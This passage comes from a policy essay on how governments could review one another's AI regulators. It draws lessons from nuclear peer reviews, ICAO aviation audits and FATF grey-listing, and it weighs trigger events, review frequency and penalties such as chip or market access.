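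Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks that models completed reliably were far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If Naam is right, a three-year cycle is less hopeless than the calculation suggests. But even if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold between meetings, which is far faster than any change nuclear regulators face.

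AI changes quickly, but some parts of its oversight need checking more often than others. Whether the commerce minister can dismiss the regulator depends on a statute, and statutes change much more slowly than AI, so a thorough review of legal protections every three years would be reasonable. Expertise needs checking far more often. Regulators could publish a short return each year with their vacancies, the number of major models released in their country, and how many of those they tested before release. Technical thresholds need a separate timetable. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to revise them yearly and another to revise them every couple of months, which only a standing expert committee could manage.

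Annual meetings of every party would be a poor substitute. Many governments already struggle to send enough people to Vienna once every three years, and AI experts are scarcer than nuclear ones, so small states would drop out first.

Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* ties extra scrutiny of developers to events such as a missed report, and a treaty could do the same for governments. The best triggers would be events that need no interpretation: the early removal of a regulator's head, a transfer to another ministry, a large budget cut, or a minister's reversal of a safety order. The government would have to notify the other parties within, say, 30 days. A small standing panel could then ask written questions and publish the answers. It would need the right to start without waiting for a majority of the parties to agree.

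Under such a rule, the United States would have had until 13 July 2025 to report the dismissal of Christopher Hanson from its nuclear regulator. With another 30 days for answers, the exchange could have been public by mid-August. The National Report that the United States finished that month did not mention the dismissal. The panel could not have reinstated Hanson, but other governments would have had an official explanation to question before the review meeting.

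### Aviation audits

The nuclear reviews carry no penalties, but some international reviews put more pressure on countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each country oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. It examines the aviation authority and the laws it works under, then publishes how fully the country meets international standards. Between audits, it can send mandatory requests for information. If auditors doubt that the authority can oversee its industry properly, they can raise a "Significant Safety Concern".

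ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national governments can enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign authorities meet them and may bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its authority does not. According to Trager and colleagues, China and the EU have related policies. Airlines can therefore lose access to the most valuable routes if their country's regulator is weak, which gives the industry a reason to want a better one.

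Countries with poor results also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses. ICAO later reported that Kyrgyzstan had resolved the safety concern.

Thailand's case is closer to the problem of separation. ICAO's auditors raised a concern about its aviation oversight in early 2015, and Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. That October, the Thai government replaced its civil aviation department, which had both regulated aviation and run airports, with a separate regulator and a separate airports department. ICAO lifted its concern two years later. By contrast, Japan took almost 16 years to separate its nuclear regulator, and did so only after a nuclear disaster. But Thailand was unusually sensitive to this pressure because it depends heavily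 on tourists who arrive by air, and one success doesn't show how often the audits work.

### Money-laundering reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries compare a country's laws with those rules, visit to interview authorities and banks, and rate the results. They also assess whether the country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes, such as supervisors making banks manage their risks. The members discuss the officials' report before FATF publishes it.

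FATF also requires the office that analyses suspicious transactions to be operationally independent and free from undue political influence, so assessors from other governments already judge an agency's independence and publish the result. They can ask how many cases the office passed to the police, or whether it needed a minister's approval. Reviewers of an AI regulator could similarly ask how many of its warnings led to action and who had to approve them.

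FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and it puts the worst cases on a "black list". It updates the lists three times a year, although full evaluations are years apart. An AI review could also combine thorough assessments every few years with more frequent updates to each country's status.

The lists matter because banks and investors read them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. This is strong evidence that grey-listing puts pressure on countries, but it doesn't show that they end up with less money laundering, which is much harder to measure.

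Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with agreements on trade and finance as the main exceptions. This gives limited support for linking an AI agreement to trade. Trade treaties may succeed because governments want more trade, so a safety treaty that restricted trade as a penalty wouldn't necessarily succeed too.

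### Penalties that might work for AI

Economic pressure works best on countries that need access to another country's market, but the most important AI regulators would be in the United States and China. FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for company ownership transparency in 2016, but FATF never put it on the grey list. Trager and colleagues also note that the major powers largely share an interest in aviation safety, while their interests in AI diverge.

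Denying chips to countries without certified regulators would be a powerful way to enforce oversight, but it would put far more pressure on China than on the United States, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply. Hatz describes a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will seem just as unfair to that country's rivals.

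Refusing models from countries with weak regulators would put some pressure on the United States too. The EU is a large market, and its AI Act already allows the Commission to restrict a model. But a ban would punish a company for its government's conduct, even if the model was safe. The American government would probably call the ban protectionism, especially since the Commission also promotes European AI.

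Penalties could also make the reviews less reliable. Nuclear regulators are somewhat candid with reviewers because the reviewers can't punish anyone. If a bad review could lead to a country losing access to chips, its regulator would have a strong reason to hide problems, and its government would dispute the wording of the report.

It would be more practical to penalise a government for avoiding review than for getting a bad one. The secretariat could keep a public list, updated several times a year, of countries that had failed to send a report, host a mission on schedule, publish the mission's findings or explain the removal of a regulator's head. Each of these failures is easy to establish, even when the country is powerful. Members could deny listed countries certain benefits, such as a vote on technical standards or acceptance of their safety tests abroad. A developer whose models had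 to go through separate tests in every market would have a commercial reason to ask its government to let the reviewers in.
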